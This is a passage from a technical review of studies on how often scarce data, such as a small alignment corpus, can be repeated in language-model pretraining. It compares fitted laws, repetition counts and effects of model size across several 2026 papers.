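They also tested whether the distribution of repeats matters. In one arrangement, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw twice. In the other, a third came from a smaller subset that it saw four times. Both arrangements contain the same number of distinct tokens and the same total number of extra exposures. Concentrating the repeats on the smaller subset raised loss by 0.0039 bits per byte (95% confidence interval 0.0033 to 0.0045). The difference was small but had the same sign in all 18 comparisons. For a developer with a choice, repeating many documents a few times is therefore better than repeating a few documents often, at least at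 these counts. Past the peak that Chudnovsky and colleagues found, concentrating the repeats lowers loss instead.

Much of the cost appears late in training, so measurements taken partway through a run can be misleading. The concentration penalty was close to zero for the first fifth of training. Halfway through, drawing half the tokens from a subset repeated 32 times gave an excess loss of 0.116, compared with 0.068 for repeating the entire corpus eight times. By the end, the run with the repeated subset had the lower excess loss, at about 0.14 compared with 0.169.

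Repetition did moderately less harm to larger models. With 20 tokens per parameter and half of the tokens from a subset repeated eight times, it raised loss on web text by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and by 0.022 at 1.2 billion. This is compatible with the 2026 study of the peak, where compute losses grew with model size. Chai and Xiong held the repeat count at eight, while Chudnovsky and colleagues compared models at whichever count was worst for each and converted the result into compute.

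### A share of one per cent

The fits above come from shares well above the 1% that a developer might give to an alignment corpus, so applying them at 1% is extrapolation and gives only a rough estimate. If the corpus of 50 million tokens were repeated 100 times, it would fill 1% of a 500-billion-token run. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 25 billion parameters. The nearest measurement is from Chai and Xiong's model with 1.2 billion parameters, where loss rose by 0.022 bits per byte at a share of 50% and eight repeats. Under their formula, cutting the share to 1% divides that increase by about 74, and going from 8 repeats to 100 multiplies it by about 16, which gives just under 0.005 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong estimate that four passes over a whole corpus raise loss by about twice as much.

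Another of their fits gives a similar answer. On web text, a subset with share h could have about 2.7 · h^−0.87 repeats while keeping the increase in loss within 0.01 bits per byte. That is 20 repeats at a share of 10% and nearly 150 at 1%. For a limit of 0.005, the corresponding fit gives a little under 80 repeats at 1%.

We can scale down Chudnovsky and colleagues' results in the same way. If the rise in loss at the worst number of repetitions is nearly proportional to the repeated text's share of training tokens, as in Chai and Xiong's formula, then a 1% share repeated the worst number of times would waste about 3% of the compute, compared with 33% for a 10% share. One percentage point of that 3% is the compute spent on the repeated text itself.

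These estimates extrapolate beyond the evidence in several ways. Chai and Xiong's formula is based on small models trained without weight decay and on no more than 32 repeats, and it contains no peak. All three estimates suggest that the harm is small, but two use the same experiments and the third takes its scaling with share from them, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

The kind of text matters too. In all three studies, the repeated sample came from the same source as the fresh text, whereas alignment documents differ from the web pages they would be mixed with. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes mixtures of fresh web text with academic papers or code repeated up to 32 times. For the papers, held-out loss on academic text rose with repetition, but it rose much less when the papers made up a smaller share of the mixture. For code, mixing in fresh web text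 made no difference. Both results concern loss on the repeated kind of text, so they provide little evidence about how well the model handles other text.

Repetition also seems to do more harm when the text is predictable. Chai and Xiong trained separate 59-million-parameter models on seven sources, repeating each source in full. The more predictable a source's words were, the more loss rose once training passed the best number of epochs for that source. After 16 epochs, loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while loss on books had not risen. Stories that a language model writes from a handful of prompts may be closer to code than to books in this respect, but none of these studies tested them.

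For a general-purpose model, loss on text outside the repeated domain is the more important measurement. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that replacing unique domain tokens with repeated ones, while keeping the proportions of high-quality domain text and web text fixed, had only a limited effect on performance outside the domain. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of giving up web text, because both versions gave up the same amount. It suggests that repeating a specialised source harms the model's predictions of that kind of text more than its general ability.

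None of this evidence measures dispositions, and all of it except the work on copying concerns prediction. The copying results are a reason for caution even where the estimated rise in loss is tiny, because an assistant relies on copying to follow instructions and to use names and figures from earlier in a conversation. A developer repeating a small corpus a hundred times could test copying directly by comparing the model with one trained on fresh text instead.

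## Mixing a scarce source with abundant text: when 15 to 20 repeats pay off

In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues at Apple mixed small, scarce sources with web text that never repeated. They looked for the share of scarce text that gave the lowest held-out loss on that kind of text. The best results often came after 15 to 20 passes over the scarce source, four or five times the usual limit when training on a corpus alone.

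The models had 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce sources were German, French and Swahili web text, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, and quality-filtered web text. They ranged from 10 million to a few billion tokens. In the language experiments, each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter.

The team kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so they could treat any point in a run as the end of a shorter run with the same share of scarce text. A single run therefore gave a curve of loss against repetition. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the team acknowledges that a different schedule might change the best repeat counts.

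### The trade-off in the share

Held-out loss on the scarce source is lowest at an intermediate share h. If h is too small, the model trains on too little of the scarce source to learn it well, while too large an h repeats the same documents too often and displaces fresh text the model would have learned from.

That share depends on how much scarce text there is. The 143-million-parameter model trained on 14.3 billion tokens, so a 20% share means 57 passes over a 50-million-token source but fewer than 6 over a 500-million-token source. In the experiments, a share that was safe with a large source could be harmful with a small one, and loss began to rise later with larger sources. When Sedova and colleagues compared runs by repetition count r instead, loss began to rise at about the same r however the run had reached it.

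Their conclusion that r alone determines when overfitting starts is too strong if it is meant to cover different model sizes. With the same 100 million German tokens and the same share, larger models levelled off earlier in training, and so after fewer passes. The larger models still reached a lower loss than the smaller ones before overfitting set in.

As a control, the team trained models with about 60 billion German tokens available, enough to avoid repetition. In these runs, more German text always lowered German loss, and no run overfitted. So the English text helped only because German was scarce.

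### How many passes were best

The best number of repeats rose steadily as training went on at a given model size, and was lower for larger models at a given number of training tokens. It reached 15 to 20 in the German experiments, and French, Swahili and mathematics followed the same pattern.

The best share varied much more than the best count. For 50 million German tokens it fell from 9.5% with 101 million parameters to 1.9% with 539 million. If both figures refer to the full training budget, the counts are nearly equal:

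- 0.095 × 10.1 billion / 50 million ≈ 19 passes
- 0.019 × 53.9 billion / 50 million ≈ 20 passes

The larger model's training budget was about five times as large, so the same number of passes over the scarce source took up about a fifth of the share it had in the smaller model's mix. The team tested the larger model only with shares that gave up to about 20 passes over this source. Its best result was at the top of that range, so more repetition might have been better still.

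The highest repeat counts came from runs with two scarce sources. A 101-million-parameter model trained for 30 billion tokens on a mix of web text, 20 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 million tokens of scientific papers. When the two scarce sources had shares proportional to their sizes, the best repeat count was about 30, which made them 12% of the run. With 25 times as much scarce text, the best count stayed below 7. This second result is weak evidence of how much repetition the model can tolerate, because the largest share the team tried was 60%, which allowed only 6 passes.

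The team set a separate count for each scarce source, 35 passes for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers, using results from mixtures with only one scarce source. This gave a lower average loss than the best proportional mixture. A developer with a small set of principles and a larger set of stories could likewise choose a separate count for each.

An approximate repeat count is usually good enough. Sedova and colleagues found that a wide range of counts, especially for small sources, did at least as well as the best count would have done with 10% less training. The best count was lower in other experiments, at about 5 for mathematics in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* and 8 to 12 in Wang and Kanamori's 520-million-parameter models.

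These repeat counts are the best for predicting text from the scarce domain, without regard to any loss of performance elsewhere. When the 539-million-parameter model had 50 million German tokens, the checkpoint with the lowest German loss averaged 51.3% on seven English benchmarks and 38.8% on their German translations. With a billion German tokens, the best mixture contained more German, and the averages were 48.6% and 42.6%. Even at the best repeat count, then, repeating 50 million tokens was a poor substitute for having more German text.

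### The law, term by term

To predict the best share without a full set of trial runs, Sedova and colleagues adapted the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. They applied it only to the scarce source, with a newly fitted constant r₁ in place of R*, so that source's effective data, D_T, still levels off as it repeats. Adding the generic text gives

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τ · D_T

The first term is the number of generic tokens. It never saturates, because the generic text is always fresh. The constant τ is the value of a fresh token from the scarce source relative to a generic one, for the purpose of predicting the scarce kind of text. If τ is 5, one new German token lowers German loss as much as five English tokens. For a given model size, the predicted loss is

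L = E + A / D_eff^α + γh

The first two terms work as in the Chinchilla law. The last term is a penalty proportional to the scarce source's share. It accounts for harm that a large share causes but effective data does not capture.

To find the best share, the team fixes D and U, calculates the predicted loss for many values of h, and picks the lowest. A little calculus shows what this search does. Raising the share swaps generic tokens for repeats. Each generic token given up removes 1 from effective data, and each repeat adds τ · exp(−(r − 1)/r₁). Without the penalty, the two balance when

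r = 1 + r₁ ln τ

The best share is then h = rU/D. If r₁ were 15.4, the value that Muennighoff and colleagues found for whole corpora, and a fresh German token were worth 3.4 English ones, the best count would be about 20. At that count, a repeated German token would be worth only 29% of a fresh one, but still about as much as the English token it replaces. So repetition can help well past the point where repeats are nearly as good as new text, provided the scarce text is valuable enough.

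Those values are only an illustration. Sedova and colleagues report none of their fitted constants in the main text or the appendices, so a developer who wants to use the law has to run a set of small experiments and refit it.

The law also cannot reproduce the curves in which loss fell and then rose. At a fixed share, longer training always increases D_eff, so the predicted loss can only fall. The law can still predict that one share will end a run with a higher loss than another.

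The second weakness is that, in the version for several model sizes, the predicted best repeat count rises with model size, whereas in the experiments it fell at a given number of training tokens. That version adds a term C/N^β, which shrinks as models grow, and replaces A with B·N^δ, where δ is positive. The data term then grows with model size while the penalty stays the same, so the penalty has less effect on the best count for larger models.

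### How good the advice is

The team fitted the fixed-size law to the first half of each set of training runs and tested it on the second half. Their measure was weighted R², the fraction of variation in loss that the formula explains, with more weight on runs that had high shares and many repeats. They compared it with a version that values every repeat as highly as fresh text:

| Scarce source | Law with repetition | Law blind to repetition |
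|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Quality-filtered web text | 0.71 | 0.14 |

A formula can fit the loss well and still predict the best share poorly, so the team also measured wasted training. They looked up the loss at the share each formula predicted to be best, then found how much earlier the true best share would have reached that loss. If a run of 10 billion tokens ends with a loss that the best share would have reached at 7.4 billion, it has wasted 26% of its tokens.

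That was the median for the new law, compared with 88% for the version that ignores repetition. In the worst tenth of cases, the new law wasted at least 76%. An older formula, which models repeats' loss of value differently, wasted a median of 31%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from accounting for repetition at all, and the exact form of the law matters less.

Predictions for a larger model were less reliable. The team fitted the multi-size law to the smaller models and tested it on the largest, where the weighted R² was 0.65 for German, 0.69 for Swahili, 0.73 for mathematics and 0.93 for French. Using the law's recommended shares wasted 58% of the tokens for German and 24% for mathematics. For French and Swahili, the recommended shares were mostly outside the range the team had tested, which they counted as total waste. The French result shows that a law can predict loss very well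 and still recommend shares that the experiments can't check.

### Widening the filter

In most of these experiments, the scarce source had a fixed size. A developer who selects the source with a quality filter can loosen the filter to get more text and repeat it less.

Sedova and colleagues scored web documents with an existing quality classifier and trained models of about 100 million parameters on mixtures of high-scoring and ordinary web text. The top 1% held 26 million tokens. The broader bands excluded it, and the largest, from the 80th to the 99th percentile, held 982 million. For the first 5 billion tokens of training, the band from the 95th to the 99th percentile gave the lowest loss. After that, the band from the 90th to the 99th was better, and at 30 billion tokens its loss was 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%.

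That comparison put the top 1% at a disadvantage. The smallest share the team tried was 10%, which in a run of 30 billion tokens meant repeating the 26 million tokens about 115 times. Fifteen to 20 passes would have needed a share of only 1.3% to 1.7%. The result shows that widening the filter is better than repeating the best documents more than 100 times, but not whether it is better than repeating them 20 times and filling the rest of the run with ordinary text.

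Further runs suggest that the advantage would be much smaller with more high-scoring text. The smallest share meant 23 passes over the top 1% when it held 132 million tokens, and 11 passes when it held 264 million. In both cases, the best losses for the different bands were close. With the largest sets, the band from the 95th to the 99th percentile stayed ahead of the broader one for all 30 billion tokens.

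The team also cut four sets to about the same size, between 132 million and 139 million tokens, so that all of them repeated equally often. Stricter filtering gave lower loss throughout training. Quality therefore helps, and the broader band beat the top 1% only because the top 1% had so few tokens.

The case for widening an alignment corpus depends on how many passes are planned. The hundred passes in the earlier pretraining example are close to the conditions where widening helped most. At the ten passes of the midtraining example, these experiments give little reason to admit weaker documents. A curator would normally keep the best documents and add to them, but the winning band in these experiments excluded them. Held-out loss also doesn't measure how off-topic documents would affect a model's conduct.

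### One formula for quality, mixture and repetition

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*InfoLaw*, 2026) handle the same trade-off with a single formula for the whole mixture. They scored English web text with two quality classifiers and divided it into six bands, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. A mixture gives each band a share of the training tokens, and a band's documents repeat if its share requires more tokens than the band holds.

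The formula adds up the "information" that a model gains from every band:

I = Σ f · U · log D · [1 − exp(−λr / log D)]

U and r are the unique tokens used from a band and their repetition count. The density f is the amount of information per token, and falls by about 60% from one band to the next. The rate λ rises slowly with model size, so a larger model takes in more on the first pass and gets less from later ones. Loss then follows from I alone:

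L = 3.74 · I^(−0.044)

Here, L is perplexity averaged over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, so it is closer to a measure of ability than the outcomes used in most of this work.

Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted the loss for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. Because the exponent is so small, even a 0.96% error in the loss corresponds to misjudging the information by about 24%. On 25 random mixtures held out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is good enough to pick out promising mixtures but not to rank those with similar losses.

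To find the best mixture for a given model and budget, the team calculated the predicted loss for 100,000 random mixtures and took the lowest. They report the results as shares. Converting these to repetition counts, for a source of 500 billion tokens whose top 5% holds 25 billion, gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of top 5% | Passes over top 5% | Passes over next 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
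| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 20 | 6.6 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 7 | 1.8 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 16 | 5.2 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the pattern as more diversity for larger models and longer training, which is true of the shares of the training mixture. But the best text repeats more often as training gets longer, because a smaller share of a much longer run is still more tokens. The predicted repeat counts agree well with those that Sedova and colleagues measured. Both sets of counts rise with the training budget, fall with model size when the budget is fixed, and reach 15 to 20.

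The figures in the table are predictions, but the team did train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on its recommended mixture, which repeated the top 5% ten times and the next 15% about three times, and used almost nothing else. This model had a lower loss than the models trained on the preset mixtures. In an earlier pair of runs with 850 million parameters, repeating the top 5% about 16 times gave a higher final loss than repeating it about 10 times, although the two runs had about the same loss early in training.

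*InfoLaw* is less useful for an alignment corpus than this agreement might suggest. It covers bands of general web text that hold billions of tokens and make up half of the mixture. In its formula, a repeat always adds some information, so repetition can do harm only by displacing fresh text. The formula has no term for a small source whose own held-out loss gets worse with repetition.

### Does generic text regularise?

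Sedova and colleagues say that high repeat counts work because generic text regularises training. The evidence that high counts work is good, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Mix, Don't Tune*. They trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, either alone or mixed with English, and compared the benefit of mixing with that of tuning weight decay and the learning rate. At 1.43 billion parameters, mixing lowered Arabic loss by 12.9% and tuning lowered it by 3.1%. At 380 million parameters, the reductions were 5.7% and 1.2%. Once English was mixed in, tuning lowered the loss by less than 1% at every size.

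Adding English also raised the number of useful passes over the Arabic text. Trained on Arabic alone with standard settings, the largest model had its lowest loss after 7 passes. The best mixture gave Arabic 10% of a 97-billion-token run, or nearly 50 passes by the end. That is well above 20, though Jeha and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced numbers of passes.

The tuned weight decay supports the regularisation account. If English already limits overfitting, a model trained on the mixture should need less weight decay. For the 600-million-parameter model, the best setting was 2.5 with Arabic alone and 0.25 with English mixed in.

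The smallest model, with about 150 million parameters, gained nothing from mixing. Jeha and colleagues say that it did not overfit the Arabic text, so there was nothing to regularise. Another possible explanation is that the mixed runs were too short. At this size they were only 2.3 billion tokens long, while the model trained on Arabic alone could continue for 20 billion and reached its lowest loss after 69 passes, or 13.8 billion tokens.

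English could also help by teaching the model facts or general patterns of reasoning that carry over to Arabic. On a set of science questions translated into Arabic, where guessing gives 25%, the largest model reached 33.6% after training on Arabic alone and 41.4% with the mixture. With 2 billion unique tokens, ten times as many, training on Arabic alone did about as well as the mixture. Jeha and colleagues estimate that, with the same settings, mixing was worth about 3 times as much unique Arabic text when measured by loss and 8 times as much when measured by accuracy on these questions. They attribute the difference to knowledge from the English text.

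The paper assumes that the improvement in loss comes from regularisation and the additional improvement in accuracy comes from knowledge gained from English. But if English teaches a model something that makes Arabic easier to predict, Arabic loss also falls, and the measurement cannot separate this effect from reduced overfitting.

The mixture law has the same ambiguity. Sedova and colleagues describe its unsaturated term as a formal version of regularisation, but the term counts generic tokens as extra data. If generic text slowed the overfitting of repeated documents, r₁ should rise with the amount of generic text, but r₁ is constant in the law.

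Wang and Kanamori ran controls that narrow the possible explanations for the harm but don't settle which is right. For their 50-million-parameter model, going from 16 to 32 passes over mathematical text and code raised held-out loss on that kind of text by 0.19 but lowered it on generic text by 0.22. The model was still improving on generic text, so the harm was not a general failure of training.

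In Wang and Kanamori's main experiments, more passes meant longer training, so they also trained three models of this size for 4 billion tokens each. Loss on the scarce domain was 0.978 when scarce text made up 80% of the training tokens and was repeated for 32 passes. It was 0.748 both at 40% with 16 passes and at 20% with 8 passes. Longer training therefore can't be the whole cause of the harm. But the runs with fewer passes also had more generic text, and Wang and Kanamori warn against calling the rise in loss memorisation or overfitting until an experiment separates the effect of repetition from that of the amount of generic text.

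One such experiment would keep the scarce source and its number of passes fixed, and replace the English with equally varied text that has little in common with that source. The result would help decide which text to mix with an alignment corpus. If generic text helps mainly by limiting overfitting, any large and varied source should work. If it helps mainly by teaching related things, ordinary writing about ethics, institutions and computing might make the repeated documents more useful than the same amount of unrelated web text would.

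## Choosing a repetition count for a larger model

Most of these repetition counts come from models with fewer than a billion parameters. A developer planning a much larger run would normally try several shares of the scarce source in short trial runs, then use the best one in the full run. This goes wrong when the source has a fixed size, because r grows with the length of the run. A share that gives two passes over the source in the trial gives 32 in a full run sixteen times as long.

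### Matching the repetition count in a short trial

Zhou and colleagues measured how large the resulting error is. They mixed web text with one scarce source, either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. The full run used about 3.8 billion tokens, and the shorter ones used a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of that. For each size and length, they tried shares of the scarce source about five percentage points apart until loss on held-out text of that kind had fallen and then risen again.

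In one set of trials, the scarce source kept its full size. In the other, the team cut the source by the same factor as the run, a method it took from the 2025 report on the MiniMax-01 model. If that factor is S, the number of passes in the trial is

r = h(D/S) / (U/S) = hD / U

S cancels, so a given share produces the same number of passes in the trial as in the full run. At a share of 15%, the full run makes 4.8 passes over 117 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and a trial one sixteenth as long makes 4.8 passes over 7.3 million.

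For the model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of Wikipedia text in the full run was 15%. The shortest trial with the full-size source gave a best share of 100%, which is 85 percentage points too high. The shortest matched trial gave 5%, which is 10 points too low. With PubMed, the error was 70 points for the trial with the full-size source and 15 points for the matched trial.

Matching looks less accurate when we convert the shares into passes over the Wikipedia text in the full run:

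| Parameters | Tokens per parameter in the full run | Best number of passes | Passes implied by the shortest matched trial | Passes implied by the shortest unmatched trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 125 | 24 | 6.4 | 32 |
| 124 million | 30 | 11 | 4.8 | 32 |
| 345 million | 11 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 757 million | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 29 |
| 1.17 billion | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 32 |

An error of 0.10 in the share means a threefold error in the number of passes. The estimate from the matched trial was too low at every size, but it was much closer than the estimate from the unmatched trial for all but the smallest model.

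For the 30-million-parameter model, matching made the prediction worse, raising the error from 0.25 to 0.55. The best mixture at this size was three quarters Wikipedia text, close to the all-Wikipedia mixture that did best in the short unmatched trial. Zhou and colleagues add that a small model needs many passes, and that one sixteenth of the source gives it too few unique tokens to learn from.

The errors at every size may have a more general cause. The matched trial shrinks the source and the run but not the model, so the model has only a sixteenth as many unique tokens per parameter as in the full run. Repetition does more harm when that ratio is low, as Chai and Xiong found with their quantity z. A trial that keeps the model at full size should therefore underestimate the best number of passes, as all five did. This is an inference from two sets of experiments, and neither team tested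 it directly.

Matching saves computation, but extrapolating from unmatched trials can be more accurate. Each run in the shortest matched trial used 6% of the full run's tokens. Without matching, the team could train at the two shortest lengths, which together use 19%, and extrapolate the trend in the best number of passes. For the largest model and Wikipedia text, this gave an error of 0.09, about the same as the single matched trial. With four lengths, the unmatched error fell to 0.014 while the matched error was still 0.109, but by then the trials had used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

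The team also mixed both scarce sources in one run. At 757 million parameters, the best mixture gave each of them 17.5%, compared with 15% for Wikipedia and 20% for PubMed when each was the only scarce source. The extra text replaced almost entirely web text. For the smaller 124-million-parameter model, the best shares fell from 35% for either source alone to 25% and 30% when both were included. A developer with two alignment sources could start from the best repetition count for each alone, then check whether the combination displaces too much generic text.

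These results are coarse. For the largest model, the team could not statistically distinguish a Wikipedia share of 15% from one of 20%, so the best repetition count might be 6.4 instead of 4.8. Steps of five percentage points are far too wide for a source that will make up 1% of a run. The team also trained most configurations only once.

### Letting the data grow with the model

A trial meant to save compute usually uses a smaller model as well as a shorter run. Jingwei Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance tested this case in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They held the number of tokens per parameter constant, at more than 100, so a model ten times larger trained on ten times as many tokens.

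Each run mixed fresh web text with one scarce domain: mathematics, code, encyclopaedic text or medical text. The scarce domain held a fortieth, a twentieth or a tenth as many unique tokens as the whole run, and the model saw it between one and seven times. The lowest held-out loss on each domain came at these counts:

| Domain | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
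| Encyclopaedic text | 3 to 4 |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 |

To compare the possible causes, Li and colleagues fitted a parabola to loss against passes for each combination of domain, model size and amount of unique data, and took its lowest point as the best number of passes. This number had a correlation of −0.944 with the lowest loss reached, so it tended to be higher in domains with lower loss. Its correlation was 0.400 with model size and 0.018 with the amount of unique data.

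The correlation with loss is strong, but it rests on only four domains. Low loss also doesn't seem to raise the best repetition count by itself. Giving a model more unique mathematics lowered its loss every time but barely changed the best count, so loss is probably a marker of the kind of text.

In the correlation of 0.018, "amount of unique data" means a fraction of the run, so the scarce source grew along with the model. A fourfold difference in that fraction hardly mattered, but the result does not cover a corpus of 50 million tokens in a run of 500 billion. That corpus would be 0.01% of the run, which is 1/250 of the smallest fraction tested.

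How well repeats replaced fresh documents also depended on the kind of text. With the domain's total share held fixed, four passes over a quarter of the mathematics gave only slightly higher loss than one pass over all of it. For encyclopaedic text, two passes did modest harm and four did much more. Code and medical text followed the same pattern as encyclopaedic text, so the advice that four passes are nearly as good as fresh data held clearly only for mathematics.

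Li and colleagues explain these results with a simplified mathematical model in which every training example contains one fact, with random noise added. Some facts are common and others rare, and a larger model has room for rarer ones. The model's error has three sources: facts it has no room for, facts it has only partly learned, and noise it has learned along with the facts. Another pass over the data reduces the error from partly learned facts but adds error from noise, and the best number of passes is where the two effects balance.

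Noisier text therefore supports fewer passes. Enlarging the model without adding data also lowers the best count, once the model is large enough, because the extra capacity goes to facts that the data barely covers. If the data grow in proportion to the model, the best count rises as

r_best ∝ D^(a/b)

where a describes how quickly facts become rarer down the list, and b how quickly their contribution to the error shrinks, with b larger than a. If a/b were one half, sixteen times the data would quadruple the best count. The rise in the experiments was much gentler. The mathematical model also repeats the entire dataset with no fresh text beside it, so it supports the direction of the trends and says little about their size.

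Lowering the learning rate early also reduced the number of passes before loss began to rise, and a constant rate allowed the most repetition. Li and colleagues suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely once the learning rate is low. Their main experiments used a constant rate, so the counts in the table may be too high for a run that ends with a long decay.

### Why model size appears to matter in opposite ways

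As model size increased, the best repetition count fell in Zhou and colleagues' experiments but rose slightly in those of Li and colleagues. Chai and Xiong repeated whole corpora, without any fresh text, in two experimental designs, and found that whether the best count rises or falls depends on what the experimenter holds fixed.

In one design, every model trained on the same billion tokens of web text. Larger models reached their lowest held-out loss after fewer passes:

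| Parameters | Best number of passes over the same 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

Larger models also got worse more quickly after that point. After 32 passes, only the models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters had a higher loss than after a single pass. Models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 passes.

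In the other design, the corpus grew with the model, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best repetition count for web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For code it fell from 3.1 to 2.5, a much smaller change than in the table.

This explains most of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues' full runs kept the scarce source and the training length nearly fixed as the model grew, so larger models had less text per parameter. Li and colleagues increased the scarce source, training length and model size together. When they instead held the amount of training data fixed, the best repetition count fell with model size, as it did for the other teams. Only the slight downward drift for code still conflicts with Li and colleagues' results, which showed a slight rise.

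The trends are more reliable than the exact counts. In the fixed-corpus design, a model with 511 million parameters had about 2 unique tokens per parameter and did best after 5.8 passes. In the other design, a model with 361 million parameters had slightly more text per parameter but did best after 4.3 passes. The training recipes differed, which may explain the difference.

An alignment corpus normally stays the same size however large the model is, so the fixed-corpus design is the relevant one. Li and colleagues advise that a count that is safe for a small model will also be safe for a larger one with the same number of tokens per parameter. That advice does not apply to a fixed corpus. Chai and Xiong summarise their fixed-corpus results with

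r_best ≈ 4.5 · (U/N)^0.51

By this formula, a tenfold increase in model size cuts the best count to about a third.

In practice, the best repetition count may fall more gently as models grow, because a larger model usually trains for longer and an alignment corpus makes up only a small part of its data. Zhou and colleagues found that longer runs raise the best count for a given model. For their largest model, it rose from 2 passes over the Wikipedia text in the shortest unmatched run to 4.8 in the longest. The German experiments by Sedova and colleagues come closest to the alignment case. With 50 million German tokens, the best count stayed at about 19 or 20 while the model and the run both grew about fivefold, so the effects of model size and run length seem to have cancelled out over this range. Production models are at least a hundred times larger, and none of these experiments tested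 models of that size.

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by first running a trial with the corpus, the training run and the model all shrunk by the same factor. Suppose the full run will train a 25-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with a corpus of 50 million tokens. A trial at one sixteenth of that scale would train a model of about 1.6 billion parameters on 31 billion tokens, with a random 3.1 million tokens of the corpus. If the corpus made up the same share of training tokens in both runs, the trial's repetition count, tokens per parameter and unique tokens per parameter would match the full run's.

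Li and colleagues compared models in this way and found that the best count rose only mildly with size, so such a trial will probably give a count slightly too low for the larger model. But they tested at most seven passes. At around a hundred, repetition can also worsen loss on general text. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the repetition count that worsened this loss most fell as models grew, almost in inverse proportion to their size. A count well below the harmful range in the trial could therefore be within it in the full run.

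### Five passes or twenty?

Even when experiments measure the same thing, held-out loss on the scarce kind of text, their best counts differ by a factor of four or more:

| | Zhou and colleagues, Wikipedia | Li and colleagues, four domains | Sedova and colleagues, 50 million German tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 3 to 125 | more than 100 | about 100 |
| Unique scarce tokens as a fraction of the run | 3% | 2.5% to 10% | 0.09% to 0.5% |
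| Share at the best count | 15% to 75% | about 8% to 60% | 1.9% to 9.5% |
| Best number of passes | 4.8 to 24 | 3 to 6 | 19 to 20 |

The length of training explains part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues' figure of about five comes from models that trained on fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, far less than developers normally use. Their smallest model trained on 125 tokens per parameter, close to the German experiments, and its best count was 24. With similar amounts of training, the two teams' results roughly agree.

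Training length cannot explain the low repetition counts that Li and colleagues found, since their models trained for at least as long, relative to their size, as those in the German experiments. The learning rate cannot explain them either, because Li and colleagues kept it constant, as did Sedova and colleagues. The limit of seven passes isn't the reason, because loss had already begun to rise within that range.

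The size of the scarce source relative to the run is a plausible explanation. If a source holds 10% as many tokens as the run, five passes take up half of training and each further pass displaces another tenth. If it holds 0.1%, twenty passes take up only 2%. Sedova and colleagues' runs with two scarce sources are consistent with this. The best count fell from about 30 to below 7 as the scarce text grew from 0.4% to 10% of the run's length, though the narrow range of shares they tested limits the second count.

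Two results count against this explanation. Li and colleagues saw almost no change in the best count between 2.5% and 10%, where displacement should already have made a difference. Zhou and colleagues' smallest model did best with 24 passes over a source that held 3% as many tokens as the run. That model is unusual because about two thirds of its parameters are in its embedding table, which leaves little capacity for memorising. But their 124-million-parameter model did best with 11 passes, after much less training per parameter than any model in Li and colleagues' experiments.

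So relative size is at most a partial explanation, and something else about the text or the training recipe probably contributes. It would be useful to repeat Li and colleagues' design with up to 30 passes over a source that has 0.1% as many tokens as the run. Until then, the German experiments are the better guide for a small alignment corpus, because their source was also a tiny fraction of the training data. If the aim is for the model to predict new alignment documents well, they make 15 to 20 passes a reasonable count to try first.

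### Does predictable text tolerate more repetition?

Li and colleagues found that domains with low loss, whose text the model predicts well, supported more passes, but Chai and Xiong found that sources with low entropy, which also seem to contain predictable text, supported fewer.

Chai and Xiong used unigram entropy, which is a different measure from loss. It is low when a source uses a small set of tokens very often. It doesn't depend on context, so shuffling all the words in a document would leave it unchanged. Loss depends on how well a model can predict each token from the tokens before it. A worked math solution can use a wide range of symbols and still have a low loss, because each line follows from the previous one.

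The two studies also measured different outcomes. Chai and Xiong measured how much loss rose after each source's best repetition count. That rise had a correlation of −0.89 with entropy, but every source kept improving for at least four passes. Li and colleagues looked at the best count itself. A source could have a high best count and still get worse quickly after reaching it.

Neither difference fully settles the case of code. When the corpus grew with the model, Chai and Xiong's best repetition counts were lower for code than for web text at every size. After twelve passes, loss on web text was still lower than after one pass, but loss on code was 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte higher. In Li and colleagues' experiments, code supported more passes than encyclopaedic or medical text. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since code could tolerate more repetition than encyclopaedic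 text but less than general web text. Li and colleagues did not test web text as a scarce source.

Another difference is that Chai and Xiong trained on each source alone, while Li and colleagues added fresh web text. Fresh text might protect code more than it protects other sources, but it made no difference to code in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*.

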